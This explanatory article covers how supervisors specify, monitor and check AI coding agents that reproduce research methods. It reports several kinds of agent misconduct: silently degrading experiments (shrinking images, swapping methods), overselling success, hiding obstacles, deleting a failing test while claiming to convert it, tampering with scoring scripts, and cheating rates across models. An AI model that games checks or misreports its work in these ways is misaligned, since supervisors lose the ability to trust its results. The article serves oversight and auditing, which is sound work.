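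When a single function was missing, agents running on GPT-4o often did fairly well without seeing the paper, because they could guess the function from the surrounding code. The paper's text became important only when more functions were missing. Guessing from context works when the missing piece is conventional, but it's a poor way to implement the one new part of an experiment.

In 29.1% of runs, the agent recovered from a crash and got the code to run, but only 18.6% of runs ended with correct code. More than a third of the repaired programs therefore ran but gave wrong results.

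Other benchmarks from 2025 set similar tasks. SciReplicate-Bench has 100 tasks from 36 papers on language processing. In each task, the model must write a function from the paper's description, with ten test cases for each function. ResearchCodeBench, by Hua and colleagues, covers code for new machine learning ideas. Agents have since moved from single functions to whole analyses, as with the 48 social science papers, but the two kinds of task are scored too differently to measure the improvement.

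### Instructions that the agent had and did not follow

The clearest case is the retina study at Moorfields, where all eight finished runs included the number of injections despite a plain instruction to leave it out. This may be partly because analysts routinely adjust for how much treatment a patient received, but the study can't confirm it.

Other cases look like simple misreading. In the corruption study, Codex with GPT-5.4 swapped the columns for two experimental conditions. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) asked early research agents to reproduce entire papers. Most models stopped before finishing, usually claiming wrongly that the instructions called for only a partial reproduction.

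Long jobs make this worse. In *ReproAgent*, a study of agents that turn papers into code, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) argue that requirements stated in the paper drop out of the agent's working context as the job goes on. The resulting code may import cleanly and pass quick tests but lack a loss term or the metric that the paper depends on. If they are right, the agent needs each requirement restated when it writes the relevant file.

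### Writing an implementation contract

An implementation contract is a checkable list, fixed before coding, of what the code must contain, what it must keep constant and what it may change. It specifies the required components, the equations, the shape of each array, the order of operations, the data and the settings. It also requires the agent to record every choice the list doesn't cover.

Kohler and colleagues' instructions for extracting methods from papers are a good model for individual lines. They forbid phrases like "socio-demographic controls" and require the name of each variable. They also call for the unit, coding and sign convention of every symbol, which would have settled the question of the Democrats' number if the papers had supplied the answer. Their example of a bad sample description is "Among invalidated respondents". The good version defines "invalidated" with a formula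 and adds the expected number of people, 1,365. An expected count takes little effort to write and can catch many errors. In the retina study, it would have exposed the runs that wrongly excluded eyes because they used a strict inequality.

Here is a contract for the hospital's private training, with illustrative settings:

1. Gradients: for a batch of B patients and a model with d parameters, compute one gradient per patient, giving an array of B rows and d columns.
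2. Clipping: measure the length of each row over all d parameters together. If it exceeds C, scale the row down to length C. Otherwise leave it alone.
3. Order: clip the rows, sum them, add noise to the sum, then divide by B. Do not average before clipping.
4. Noise: at every step, draw d new independent values from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ × C.
5. Fixed: the training file, the model, B = 250, C = 1, σ = 1.2 and 4,000 steps.
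6. Free to change: anything that only affects speed or memory, such as processing a batch in pieces, provided that the code still clips every patient's gradient separately.
7. Record: before the full run, list every choice not covered above, with the file, the line and the reason.

Line 3 rules out the swapped order, and line 1 makes the swap easy to spot, because code that averages first has only one row when it clips. Line 2 includes the words "over all d parameters together" because a programmer might otherwise clip each layer of the network separately. With four layers, each clipped to length 1, one patient's whole gradient could have length 2 (the square root of 4), and the noise would be half what it should be. Line 6 allows the usual way of saving memory but not the shortcut of clipping small groups of patients at once.

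There is little direct evidence that a tighter description produces better code. Kohler and colleagues replaced their structured description with a looser, free-form one for ten papers and two agents. Grades fell by about a third of a step on average, which is within the variation between repeated runs. However, both descriptions were fairly thorough, so the test didn't compare a contract with a vague request. A contract's more certain benefit is that whoever checks the code can compare it with line 3, which isn't possible with a phrase like "clipped at 1 with Gaussian noise".

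### PaperBench and its 8,316 checks

PaperBench is the largest attempt to break methods into checkable requirements. OpenAI released it in 2025 to test whether agents could reproduce machine learning research from scratch. Starace and colleagues chose 20 papers from a leading conference and wrote a rubric for each with one of its original authors. Each rubric is a tree that starts with the requirement to reproduce the paper's core contributions and splits it into smaller requirements, until an expert who knows the paper could check each one in under 15 minutes. Each final item gets a pass or a fail, and the score for each higher requirement is the weighted average of the scores directly below it.

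The 20 rubrics contain 8,316 final items, ranging from 69 for the simplest paper to 1,963 in the longest rubric. Fewer than half (3,674) are about whether the code contains a correct implementation. Another 4,076 are about whether a particular experiment ran, and 566 are about whether the results match the paper. The longest rubric, which mostly lists runs to carry out, accounts for nearly a quarter of all the items.

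The rubric's items can be very exact. One requires code that sorts a reward into 32 bins by rescaling it to between 0 and 1, multiplying by 32 and rounding down. A reward of exactly 1 gives 32, but 32 bins counted from 0 end at 31, so the programmer still has to decide where the largest reward goes. This gap remained even though researchers drafted the rubric, colleagues reviewed it and an author of the paper approved it, which suggests that no contract will close every gap.

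Each rubric took many tens of hours of work over several weeks. Starace and colleagues selected papers that seemed detailed enough to reproduce, but still had to write an addendum of clarifications for every one. The original code could not replace a rubric because it was often incomplete or contained bugs.

Grading one attempt by hand also takes tens of hours, so the researchers built an LLM judge that grades each item separately. They compared its grades with human grades on partial reproductions of five papers. With o3-mini, a small OpenAI model of the time, the judge reached an F1 score of 0.83. F1 accounts for both missed passes and false passes; a perfect judge scores 1, and random guessing scored 0.49. Grading with o3-mini cost about $66 per paper, compared with an estimated $1,200 for an expert. With the larger o1 model, the judge scored 0.84 and cost $830 per paper.

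The judge was also right on about 83% of items. The average rubric has 416 items, so at that rate around 70 verdicts per paper would be wrong. Some of these errors cancel out in an overall score, so they matter less for comparing models than for a supervisor who needs to know whether one particular line of the contract holds. For that supervisor, a wrong verdict on the clipping order would matter more than dozens of others. Newer models probably judge better, but these figures don't show by how much.

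When PaperBench launched, the best agent in the main test scored 21.0%. On three of the papers, the best of three attempts by machine learning PhDs scored 41.4% after 48 hours of work, while o1 scored 26.6%. Scores for most recent systems come from a cheaper variant, PaperBench Code-Dev, which grades only the code, without running it. On that variant, o1 scored 43.4% in 2025, and Hu and colleagues report 73.7% for their system and 73.5% for a rival, DeepCode. Both systems used Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer models have overtaken.

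A score of 73.7% is a weighted share of items, not the share of papers that came out right, and a single wrong item can make an experiment fail. Scores on the variant are also weak evidence of whether the experiments work. For o1, they had a correlation of only 0.48 with scores on the full test.

### ReproAgent: a contract that follows the code

PaperBench hides its rubric from the agent and uses it only for grading. Hu and colleagues' system, ReproAgent, gives the agent a contract to work from. A language model writes the contract from the paper before any coding starts, in two parts called channels.

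One channel holds requirements taken from the paper. A sample entry concerns elastic weight consolidation, a technique that stops a model forgetting an old task while it learns a new one. It penalises changes to the parameters that mattered most for the old task. The entry quotes the paper's formula, points to the passage it came from and lists what the code must do:

- compute the importance of each parameter from the original model, on the data that model was trained on;
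- add the penalty (λ/2) × Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θ*ᵢ)² to the loss, where θᵢ is a parameter's current value, θ*ᵢ its old value and Fᵢ its importance;
- use λ = 10,000 by default.

The other channel deals with what the paper leaves out. It collects code from related projects that the paper cites, such as code for a standard way of preparing the data, and attaches each piece to the requirement it supports. The benchmark's rules exclude the paper's own code.

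The requirements are frozen once planning ends. Each requirement must belong to a part of the plan and to at least one file, and the agent must record which lines of code implement it. The agent also lists the choices it inferred because the contract didn't specify them. A reviewing step then marks each requirement as passed, missing, in the wrong place or inconsistent with the paper. Requirements that fail go back for repair a limited number of times, and the final diagnostics show any remaining failures.

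Hu and colleagues measured the effect by removing one channel at a time, using a cheaper model, Gemini 3 Flash:

| PaperBench Code-Dev score | Full contract | Without the paper's requirements | Without related code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 20 papers | 39.7 | 25.6 | 21.6 |
| *Sample-specific Masks* | 53.8 | 21.3 | 28.0 |
| *Bridging Data Gaps* | 50.6 | 38.4 | 13.9 |

The full contract scored higher on all 20 papers, so the gain is unlikely to be luck, even with only one run per paper and setting. Its cause is less clear, because the version without requirements also lacked the review that checks them. The 14.1-point drop therefore combines the benefits of stating requirements and checking them. PaperBench's scoring may also favour this design, since it rewards code that covers a long list of items taken from the paper, and ReproAgent begins by making such a list.

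The losses differed between the two papers in the table. For *Sample-specific Masks*, the code written without requirements still ran, but it lacked the comparison methods and ablations that the paper names, which should worry a supervisor. For *Bridging Data Gaps*, removing the related code mostly meant losing the project's file layout, saved checkpoints and training logs, which are useful but not part of the method. Related code also carries a risk when the method is new, because the AI may copy from it the familiar versions that the method departs from.

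DeepCode has no contract of this kind, yet it and ReproAgent each won on 10 of the 20 papers. ReproAgent's overall lead is therefore not evidence that contracts help either.

### Can anyone specify research in advance?

PaperBench and ReproAgent both start from a finished paper. A researcher with a new idea doesn't have one, and often learns what the method should be by trying it. They may find on the first run that the data need cleaning or that the training is unstable. Writing rubrics took weeks even when the answers were known, and a description that specified everything would in effect be the program. Kohler and colleagues come close to this position in the April version of their paper, where they suggest treating the code as the authoritative account of what the researchers did and the paper as the explanation of why.

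That division works for published research whose authors vouch for their code. It fails when a supervisor is deciding whether to trust code an agent wrote, because comparing the code with itself can't reveal an error. The supervisor needs a statement of the method that doesn't come from the program. It can be short, since it only has to cover decisions that would change what the experiment tests. The hospital's contract has seven lines and leaves hundreds of programming decisions to the agent.

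The contract can also change. Suppose the agent's list of unlisted choices includes "shuffled the patients and took them 250 at a time". Ordinary training draws batches this way, but the usual calculation of ε for DP-SGD assumes that each patient enters each batch independently at random. The contract didn't specify how to draw batches, so the supervisor adds a line that does, dates it, keeps the old version and notes whether anyone had yet seen a result. Runs made under the old version keep that version's label. The contract is now better than the supervisor could have made it at the start, and a reader can see what changed and when.

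The dates matter because a contract that changes freely can end up describing whatever the code happens to do. If the supervisor had instead amended line 3 to allow averaging first, after seeing that it gave better accuracy, the code would pass every check and the patients would have lost their protection. An agent should therefore be able to propose a revision but not to approve it. (Fixing a description before the results are known also helps when checking the final report.)

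The record of unlisted choices can include only those the agent identifies as choices, and revision can't fix this. An agent that has always seen gradients clipped after averaging may use that order without recording it as a choice. Where a method departs from common practice, it is safer to name the usual version and forbid it, as in line 3.

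## Supervising the build: what agents substitute when a step fails or a score is at stake

An agent can start out following the contract and abandon part of it hours later. When memory runs out, a download fails, the job reaches its time limit or the score comes out too low, changing the experiment is often the easiest way to go on. A clearer description doesn't prevent this, because the agent may know exactly what the method requires and still be unable to run it.

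### When memory runs out

*Beyond Execution* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how this can happen, and the version here adds a few details. The contract for a medical imaging experiment requires images of 256 × 256 pixels, in batches of 32.

1. The training program needs more memory than the graphics processor has, and it stops with an error.
2. The agent looks for something to make smaller. It adds a line to the data-loading code that shrinks every image to 64 × 64 pixels.
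3. The program now runs to the end and reports a plausible accuracy.
4. The agent writes a summary of the results and doesn't mention the image size.

Each image now has a sixteenth of the pixels, and a tumour that was 8 pixels wide is 2 pixels wide. If the experiment compares two methods of finding small tumours, it may show no difference between them because the images have lost the detail.

Gradient accumulation would have solved the memory problem without changing the method. The program processes four groups of eight images, averages their gradients and then updates the model once. Only eight images have to fit in memory at a time. The run takes longer, but the update is the same apart from rounding. If four images have gradients of 2, 4, 6 and 8, the average is 5. Split into two pairs, they average 3 and 7, which also average to 5.

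Even this repair can change some methods. Batch normalisation, a common type of network layer, rescales its inputs using averages over the images processed together, so groups of eight give different values from a batch of 32. Contrastive methods train a model to tell each example apart from the others in its batch, which is easier in a smaller group. In the hospital's private training, the program must add noise once per batch. If it splits 250 patients into five groups and adds the full noise to each, the total noise is √5 (about 2.2) times the intended amount.

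### What went wrong in 30 reproductions

Yu and colleagues built ABE-Ralph, a system that gives a coding agent a contract for reproducing a published machine learning method and checks the agent's work as it proceeds. They used it on 30 well-known methods and reported that 93% of the runs executed robustly, but only 13 of the 30 had none of the five kinds of failure they define. The other 17 had 33 failures between them.

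| Kind of failure | Runs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete execution | 16 | For DDIM, an image generator, the agent completed 4 of 12 planned conditions |
| Silent protocol degradation | 6 | The trained weights for PEGASUS, a summarising model, failed to download, so the agent trained it from scratch |
| Method integrity collapse | 5 | In a system that should write answers from retrieved documents, the agent replaced the writing model with a text lookup |
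| Scale-driven conclusion inversion | 4 | With little data, a shallower version of U-Net, an image-outlining network, beat the full version |
| Quantitative key mismatch | 2 | For GraphSAGE, a method for analysing networks, the results file used "acc" where the checker expected "accuracy" |

The worst report came from an agent using PPO, a method that trains a model by trial and error. All nine of its runs on simulated walking bodies crashed. The agent still claimed success at this kind of control, based on the much simpler task of balancing a pole on a cart.

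Some of these failures are not divergences from the method. A results file with the wrong label causes problems in the checking software, but its numbers may be correct. Incomplete execution only leaves a gap in the evidence. Conclusion inversion can happen when a faithful implementation is too small to show the method's advantage, and the contract itself may cause this. The contract that Yu and colleagues print for DPR, a text-retrieval method, specifies a reduced-scale reproduction on a laptop graphics card with 8 GB of memory. More hardware might have helped here, although faster processors did not raise Codex's review scores in the ResearchArena experiment.

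Protocol degradation and method collapse come closest to divergence, and together they affect 11 of the 30 runs. That figure is too high, because in two of the method-collapse cases the fault was a comparison the agent never ran, and in a third the training was unstable, which leaves eight. The paper's accounts also disagree in places. Its appendix says the document-retrieval system answered from the language model's memory and doesn't mention a text lookup. The appendix also lists DPR as clean, although the main text uses DPR as its example of a key mismatch.

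#### Three layers of checking

ABE-Ralph checks a finished run in three ways. The quantitative check asks whether the new method beat its rival, as it did in the original paper, and whether its score is close enough to the original:

|m − m*| / |m*| ≤ tolerance

Here m is the reproduced score and m* is the published one. For DPR, the published score on one measure is 0.78 and the tolerance is 5%, so a reproduced score from about 0.74 to 0.82 passes. The semantic check uses a language model to judge whether the experiment supports the paper's claims. The structural check parses the code and looks for the components listed in the contract.

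Yu and colleagues then removed one layer at a time. The full system scored 44.2 out of 100. The score fell by 0.7 points without the quantitative layer, 1.6 without the structural layer, and 5.5 without the semantic layer. Removing the semantic layer also made scores vary much more between runs. They conclude that the semantic check matters most and that matching numbers are a poor safeguard.

That conclusion is plausible, but the experiment supports it only weakly. According to the appendix, the researchers removed instructions from the agent's prompts, such as one to audit its work in depth and look for root causes. The result therefore shows how much those instructions helped the agent, not how many shortcuts a later check would catch. The score combines code layout, crashes, rigour and completeness, and does not directly measure agreement with the method. Elsewhere in the paper, the full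 system scores 58.8 on what appears to be the same scale, and Yu and colleagues don't explain the gap.

Ordinary Claude Code, given prompts with the same requirements as ABE-Ralph's contracts, scored 78 for alignment with the original method, against 90 for ABE-Ralph. Yu and colleagues report that Claude Code often skipped network layers or reduced image resolution to get a program to finish, though they don't count the cases. Including the requirements in the prompt evidently did not prevent the agent from violating them.

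### How a long job drifts

*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts at the research lab Lossfunk to take a machine learning idea from conception to paper. Gemini 2.5 Pro planned the experiments and evaluated the output, and Claude Code, using models from 2025, wrote and ran the code. Three of the ideas failed during coding or evaluation. The fourth, about detecting attempts to trick chatbots into unsafe answers, became a paper at a conference for research with AI authors.

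Trehan and Chopra use the term "implementation drift" for an agent's gradual shift from the specified method to something simpler and more familiar. In their clearest example, the idea was to combine a world model (a network that predicts how an environment will respond to an action) with a planner that searches a tree of possible futures. The new part was training the two together by passing the planner's errors back through the search into the world model.

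The planner could handle only one situation at a time, but the training loop gave it whole batches. After an hour the program had completed less than 1% of its training steps, and it kept reaching the cloud service's time limit. Claude Code treated the slowness as an error to fix, so it dropped the tree search and rewrote the training script as an actor-critic method, a standard design in which one network chooses actions and another estimates their value. In its note on the change, Claude Code wrote that the new version kept the project's core idea and was much more efficient.

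The agent recorded this divergence, but its note was reassuring, and a supervisor who read nothing else might have let the divergence pass. The evaluating agent pointed out that the program should no longer be called the tree-search method. It also noticed that the test environment was too easy to show a difference between the new method and the baseline, so the experiment would have been uninformative even if the method had been implemented correctly.

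Another idea was to have a world model learn to reproduce a vision model's representation of a scene instead of the scene's pixels. When Claude Code rewrote the baseline in a different software library, it passed in zeros instead of real rewards, so the part of the program that learns from rewards had nothing to learn. Another line of code prevented the new idea from training the model. The baseline scored 95% below its published level. The agent still announced "Hypothesis successfully validated!" because the new method had matched the baseline, which can easily happen when both programs are broken.

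Trehan and Chopra trace such false successes to evaluators that read the agent's reports instead of the raw logs. ABE-Ralph may have the same weakness. In the pseudocode for its semantic check, the judge receives the paper's claims and the agent's report, so it could miss a change that the report leaves out.

Lossfunk's team responded by separating writing code from running it, with tests in between, and by requiring a log at the end of every session. They didn't compare runs with and without these measures. The study provides good evidence of how drift happens but little evidence of how often, because it covered only four ideas and used models that newer ones have since replaced.

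### When the agent works towards a score

An agent can depart from the intended method to raise a score, even when nothing crashes. Reward hacking is raising a measured score in a way that defeats the purpose of the measurement. In research code, the score usually comes from a script that calculates accuracy or speed. The script does not check whether the program contains the intended method, so an agent can score well with a program that contains something else. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gives two simple examples from programming tests: writing the expected answers into the program and editing the test files.

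Reinforcement learning can teach this habit, because a model attempts a task many times and the training strengthens whatever earned a high reward. NIST, the US standards agency, warns that developers must design these tasks carefully or the model may settle on an unintended solution. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models that exploited bugs in scoring code, yet disavowed such strategies when asked and showed that they knew users would object, so misunderstanding does not always explain the behavior.

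Optimising a score can also produce bad code when the agent has no such knowledge. Suppose an agent writes 20 versions of a program and keeps the highest-scoring one. Each version independently has a 5% chance of containing an error that inflates its score, such as test data leaking into the training set. If an inflated score always beats an uninflated one, the chance that the winning version contains an error is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%.

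#### Current rates

The security startup Gray Swan tests how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs with cheating, averaged over 25 scenarios, for 20 models. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes the test and reports further results. These are some of the rates in December 2026:

| Model | Runs with cheating |
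|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The choice of model clearly matters, but small differences in the table may not. The uncertainty range for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, is 1.2% to 7.8%.

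These figures are not rates of reward hacking in research code. Besides tampering with a scorer, Gray Swan counts reaching a goal in a way that undermines it and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up disk space deleted a large file that another team was still using. The scenarios also offer an opportunity to cheat, which many research tasks may not.

Low rates of cheating add up over a long project, as Gray Swan points out in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. If an agent meets 20 independent situations like those in the test, the chance that it cheats at least once is 57% at a rate of 4.1% and 15% at a rate of 0.8%.

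#### Obstacles that the agent doesn't mention

A model that rarely cheats can still fail to report problems. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that these two models took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks, but in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. This is a serious weakness for anyone supervising an agent, because a missing file is the sort of problem that leads an agent to substitute something else. OpenAI found that extra instructions in Codex substantially reduced the omissions.

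*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Selena Zhang, Transluce, 2026) used LLM judges to examine 8,600 real coding sessions. The judges found that the agent severely oversold its success in 1.8% of sessions from a public collection and 0.1% of Transluce's own sessions. In one session, the agent noted in its reasoning that it had removed a failing test, then told the user it had converted the tests. The rates include only flagrant or consequential cases, so counting milder omissions would raise them.

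Instructions don't always work as well as they did in Codex. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reports a test in which the rate of reward hacking rose from 80% with the original prompt to 95% when the prompt asked for only the methods the task's designer had likely intended.

### Mistake, compromise or reward hacking

Suppose the contract requires a test on 10,000 images, and a checker finds that the code uses `test_images[:1000]`, the first 1,000. The line could have got there in at least three ways:

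- **Mistake.** The agent limited the test set while debugging and forgot to remove the limit.
- **Unreported compromise.** The full test kept reaching the time limit, so the agent shortened it and didn't say so.
- **Reward hacking.** The agent noticed that the first 1,000 images gave a higher score than the full set, and kept them for that reason.

The code is identical in all three cases, and the agent's written reasoning may not show which one occurred. *Why do models task game*, an Alignment Forum post, notes that when models misrepresent their work, the reasoning often contains no planned deception. A typical line is "Let me summarize what I've done." Gabor and colleagues found that an LLM judge was highly effective at recognising reward hacking, but only in unambiguous cases. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, warns that human inspection and LLM judges can both be unreliable.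 The benchmark therefore uses tasks with planted loopholes, so that software can detect when an agent uses one.

The checker can begin without knowing the cause. They should first establish exactly how the code differs from the contract, then find every result that came from the changed code, and then run the test on all 10,000 images.

The cause matters more when the supervisor is deciding where else to look. If the agent made a mistake, the supervisor should search for other debugging limits. If it made a compromise, it makes sense to check every step that was slow or short of memory. If it was chasing the score, every number it could influence is suspect, and the supervisor should recalculate the scores with a script the agent cannot edit.

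### Which repairs to allow

It isn't practical to forbid all changes, because research code breaks constantly. A supervisor can instead decide in advance which repairs keep the method. The following rules would suit many machine learning experiments:

| Problem | The agent may do this and log it | The agent must ask before doing this |
|---|---|---|
| Out of memory | Split batches into groups, if nothing in the method depends on the whole batch | Shrink the images, the model or the dataset |
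| Time limit | Save the program's state and resume later | Cut training steps, repeated runs or comparison methods |
| Failed download | Try again, or use an identical copy from elsewhere | Use different data, generated data or untrained weights |
| Crash in one component | Correct the error | Replace or skip the component |
| Low score | Look for errors in the code | Change the test data, the metric or the scoring script |

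The last row needs some care because an agent that looks for errors only after a low score will tend to remove the errors that lower the score and leave those that raise it. The agent should make the same checks after a high score.

If the permitted repairs don't work, the agent must stop and ask. In *When agents prefer hacking to failure*, an experiment with four 2025 models, agents given an impossible sorting task often tampered with the evaluation to pass its tests, even when the prompt explicitly prohibited this. An agent told to succeed at an impossible task without cheating has no acceptable outcome. The contract should therefore let the agent report "could not run" as a valid result, and the supervisor has to accept it as one.

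Stopping to ask delays the work, particularly when a job fails overnight and nobody is there to answer. One compromise is to let the agent run the reduced experiment under a separate label until someone replies. The supervisor can then use it as a rough trial, provided that its results never replace those of the planned experiment.

### The deviation log

A deviation log lists every change the agent makes to the agreed method or to the way the code carries it out. For the shrunken images, an entry might look like this:

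| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Requirement | Images of 256 × 256 pixels |
| What failed | Out of memory at the first training step |
| Repairs tried | Groups of eight images, then groups of four |
| Change | Images resized to 64 × 64 in `data.py`, line 41 |
| Results affected | Runs 12 to 15 |
| Results seen before the change | None |
| Approval | Not yet given; runs labelled "reduced size" |

The line about results already seen helps a reader judge whether the score influenced the decision. The list of affected runs shows the checker which numbers came from which version.

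Trehan and Chopra's instructions for session logs are a useful starting point. At the end of each session, the agent had to add an entry recording the work it had finished, its technical decisions with the reasons for them, and the exact names of the files it had changed. It could not delete or summarise old entries. Trehan and Chopra didn't specifically tell the agent to record departures from the plan, so a supervisor should add that instruction.

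An agent can leave a change out of its own log, as the session with the deleted test shows, so the supervisor also needs records the agent doesn't write. Version control, which stores every saved state of the code, shows what changed between two runs. A small launch script outside the agent's control can record the settings, the number of examples, the dimensions of the first batch and the number of training steps completed. In the imaging example, that script would have recorded 64 × 64 pixel images regardless of what the agent wrote in its summary.

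### Warning signs in the code

Substitutions often leave traces that a text search can find. This short piece of Python contains two of them:

```python
try:
    scans = load_scans("train/")
except Exception:
    scans = make_random_scans(500)
```

The program tries to load the medical scans. If anything goes wrong, even a misspelt folder name, it catches the error and trains on 500 random images instead. The run then finishes without showing a message. For an experiment, it would be much better to let the program crash.

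| Sign | Terms to search for | A case |
|---|---|---|
| Fallback branch | `fallback`, `default`, `from scratch` | PEGASUS trained without its downloaded weights |
| Caught exception | `except`, `pass`, `continue` | The random scans above |
| Synthetic or dummy data | `random`, `dummy`, `mock`, `synthetic` | Zeros in place of rewards at Lossfunk |
| Reduced size | `resize`, `[:1000]`, `max_steps`, `fast`, `debug` | A Lossfunk program that kept its heavy computation behind a `--fast` option |
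| Constant in place of a result | Numbers assigned to `accuracy` or `score` | The hard-coded benchmark scores in a Kimi Code paper |
| Disconnected component | `detach`, `no_grad`, functions that nothing calls | The Lossfunk loss that could not train its model |

Searching the code's comments can also help. In the Lossfunk project with the `--fast` option, the agent had called its program a "quick and safe MVP-skeleton", a bare first version, in a comment. ABE-Ralph searches its verification results for similar phrases, including "substituted", "never started" and "random init". Such a search can find a change only if the agent or a reviewer has described it.

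Most matches will be harmless. Tests often use dummy data, many programs need random numbers, and code that catches an exception may do so only to retry a download. The checker has to trace each match to see whether the experiment used that line and whether it affected a result. A search that finds nothing is weak reassurance, because a formula can be wrong in code that has no fallback or dummy data. For example, every search in the table would miss code that averages the hospital's gradients before clipping them.

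## Reading the code against the method

To find the swapped clipping, somebody has to compare the code with the contract. Doing this without running the program is a static check. A person or a language model can carry it out, and the steps are much the same for both:

1. Split the method description into claims that can each be right or wrong. "Clip each gradient and add noise" is two claims, because code can do one without the other.
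2. Find the code that should carry out each claim.
3. Check that the reported run used that code, with the right settings.
4. Mark the claim as matched, partial, mismatched or not found.
5. Go through the code in the other direction, looking for steps that affect the results but don't appear in the description.

*Dude* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses these four marks to compare papers with their code. A claim is "partial" if the code does only some of what the claim requires, or does it only under certain conditions. "Not found" means that the reader searched the most likely place first, then the related code, and found nothing relevant.

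### Code that is present but has no effect

Step 3 needs the most care, because a program can contain the right calculation and not use the result. Baumgärtner and Gurevych give several examples from published research. In one, the paper defines a language model's confidence on a question as the share of its sampled answers that are correct. The code calculates that average but passes on the maximum instead. A model that gets one answer right out of ten should have a confidence of 0.1, but the code gives it 1. A reader who searched for the average would find it and could easily mark the claim as matched.

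Another paper describes training spread over many computers, each of which adds up the gradients from several batches of data before sending back its result. In the code, the loop over the batches exits after the first one, and the lines that add up the gradients are commented out.

Settings can mislead a reader in the same way. A program may take a value from a default in the code, a configuration file or the launch command, which usually overrides the other two. The reader therefore needs the settings that were recorded during the run. In one of the published cases, a default switched on batch normalisation in a network that the paper described without it.

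A reader can miss some mismatches even when looking carefully at the right line. One paper penalises negative values of a quantity ξ with the formula min(ξ, 0)². The code uses `clamp(xi, min=0)`, which looks similar but sets negative values to zero, so it penalises positive values instead. Calculating the penalty by hand for ξ = −2 exposes the error, because the paper's formula gives 4 and the code gives 0.

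### The hospital's code, line by line

Suppose the agent wrote this for the hospital's private training:

```python
def clip_each(grads, C):
    lengths = grads.norm(dim=1, keepdim=True)
    return grads * (C / lengths).clamp(max=1)

def private_step(model, x, y, cfg):
    optimizer.zero_grad()
    loss = loss_fn(model(x), y).mean()
    loss.backward()
    clip_grad_norm_(model.parameters(), cfg.clip)
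    for p in model.parameters():
        noise = torch.randn_like(p.grad)
        p.grad += noise * cfg.sigma * cfg.clip / cfg.batch_size
    optimizer.step()
```

The function `clip_each` does what line 2 of the contract requires, but the code never calls it. Instead, the `.mean()` at the end of the loss line, which is easy to overlook, averages the patients' losses. The gradient of an average loss is the average of the patients' gradients, so `clip_grad_norm_` receives only one gradient for the whole batch.

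Suppose also that the configuration file sets the clipping threshold to 1, but the agent launched the program without that file. The log shows that the run used the program's default of 10. The reader's marks would look like this:

| Contract line | What the code did in this run | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| 1. One gradient per patient | Computed one gradient for the batch | Mismatched |
| 2. Clip each patient's gradient, measured over all parameters together | Measured over all parameters together, but clipped only the average | Partial |
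| 3. Clip, sum, add noise, divide by B | Averaged, clipped, added noise | Mismatched |
| 4. New noise at every step, with standard deviation σ × C on the sum | Drew new noise, already divided by B to suit an average | Matched |
| 5. B = 250, C = 1, σ = 1.2, 4,000 steps | Used C = 10 | Mismatched |
| 7. A record of unlisted choices | No record in the run's files | Not found |

Line 4 matches the method because adding noise of σ × C / B to an average is equivalent to adding noise of σ × C to a sum. But that amount of noise protects patients only if the code has clipped each patient's gradient. This code has not, so the noise is 500 times too small. Whether one line is marked as a match can depend on how other lines were marked, so a reader who finds a mismatch should recheck any line they marked on the assumption that the mismatched step was correct.

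The reader then works from the code to the contract. The file that loads the data contains this line:

```python
x = (x - x.mean(0)) / x.std(0)
```

One line of the code rescales each measurement by its average and spread over all the patients. This is a routine way to prepare data, but the contract doesn't mention it, so someone working only from the contract wouldn't look for it. The line computes the averages and spreads from the patients' records without adding noise, so the privacy guarantee for the training doesn't cover them. The supervisor could have them computed from public data instead and add that to the contract.

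Reading in this direction also turns up code that no description needs to mention, such as progress bars and file paths. A step is important if changing it would alter a reported number or what the number means. The programmer's sense of what is trivial is a poor guide. *Do Papers Tell the Whole Story?* (2026), a study of bioinformatics software, found that mismatches between papers and code most often came from details the authors had thought non-essential.

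### What language models miss

Baumgärtner and Gurevych built their SCICOQA dataset to measure how well language models do this kind of reading. They collected 10,636 user reports from 1,890 code repositories. A small language model picked out 232 that seemed to describe a mismatch with a paper, and the researchers read these and kept 59. GPT-5 extracted another 132 candidates from 171 reports by people who had tried to reproduce published work, and the researchers kept 65. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 then checked these 124 candidates against the papers and the code, and a person settled their disagreements, which left the 92 real cases.

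Nearly all the real cases come from AI research. To add cases and cover other fields, the researchers had GPT-5 plant 543 mismatches in the code of 204 papers, half of them from outside computer science. Most of the planted mismatches affect only a few lines in a single file.

Each of 22 models received a paper and its code in one prompt and listed the discrepancies it found. An LLM judge decided whether the list included the known one. These are the shares that four of the leading models found:

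| Model | Real cases | Planted cases | Real cases, without the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.7% | 56.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 46.7% | 64.3% | 23.9% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 42.4% | 47.1% | 17.4% |
| GPT-5 | 41.3% | 70.0% | 29.3% |

The best result on real cases is 43 out of 92 (46.7%). GPT-5 Mini probably beat the larger GPT-5 in part because it reported more discrepancies per paper (5.3 versus 4.6), which gave it more chances to find the known one.

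The last column shows the results when the models had only the code. They still found about half as many real cases as before. Code repositories often include a summary of the paper, and a model may have learned about a well-known paper in training. Neither is likely to help with a new experiment run by an agent.

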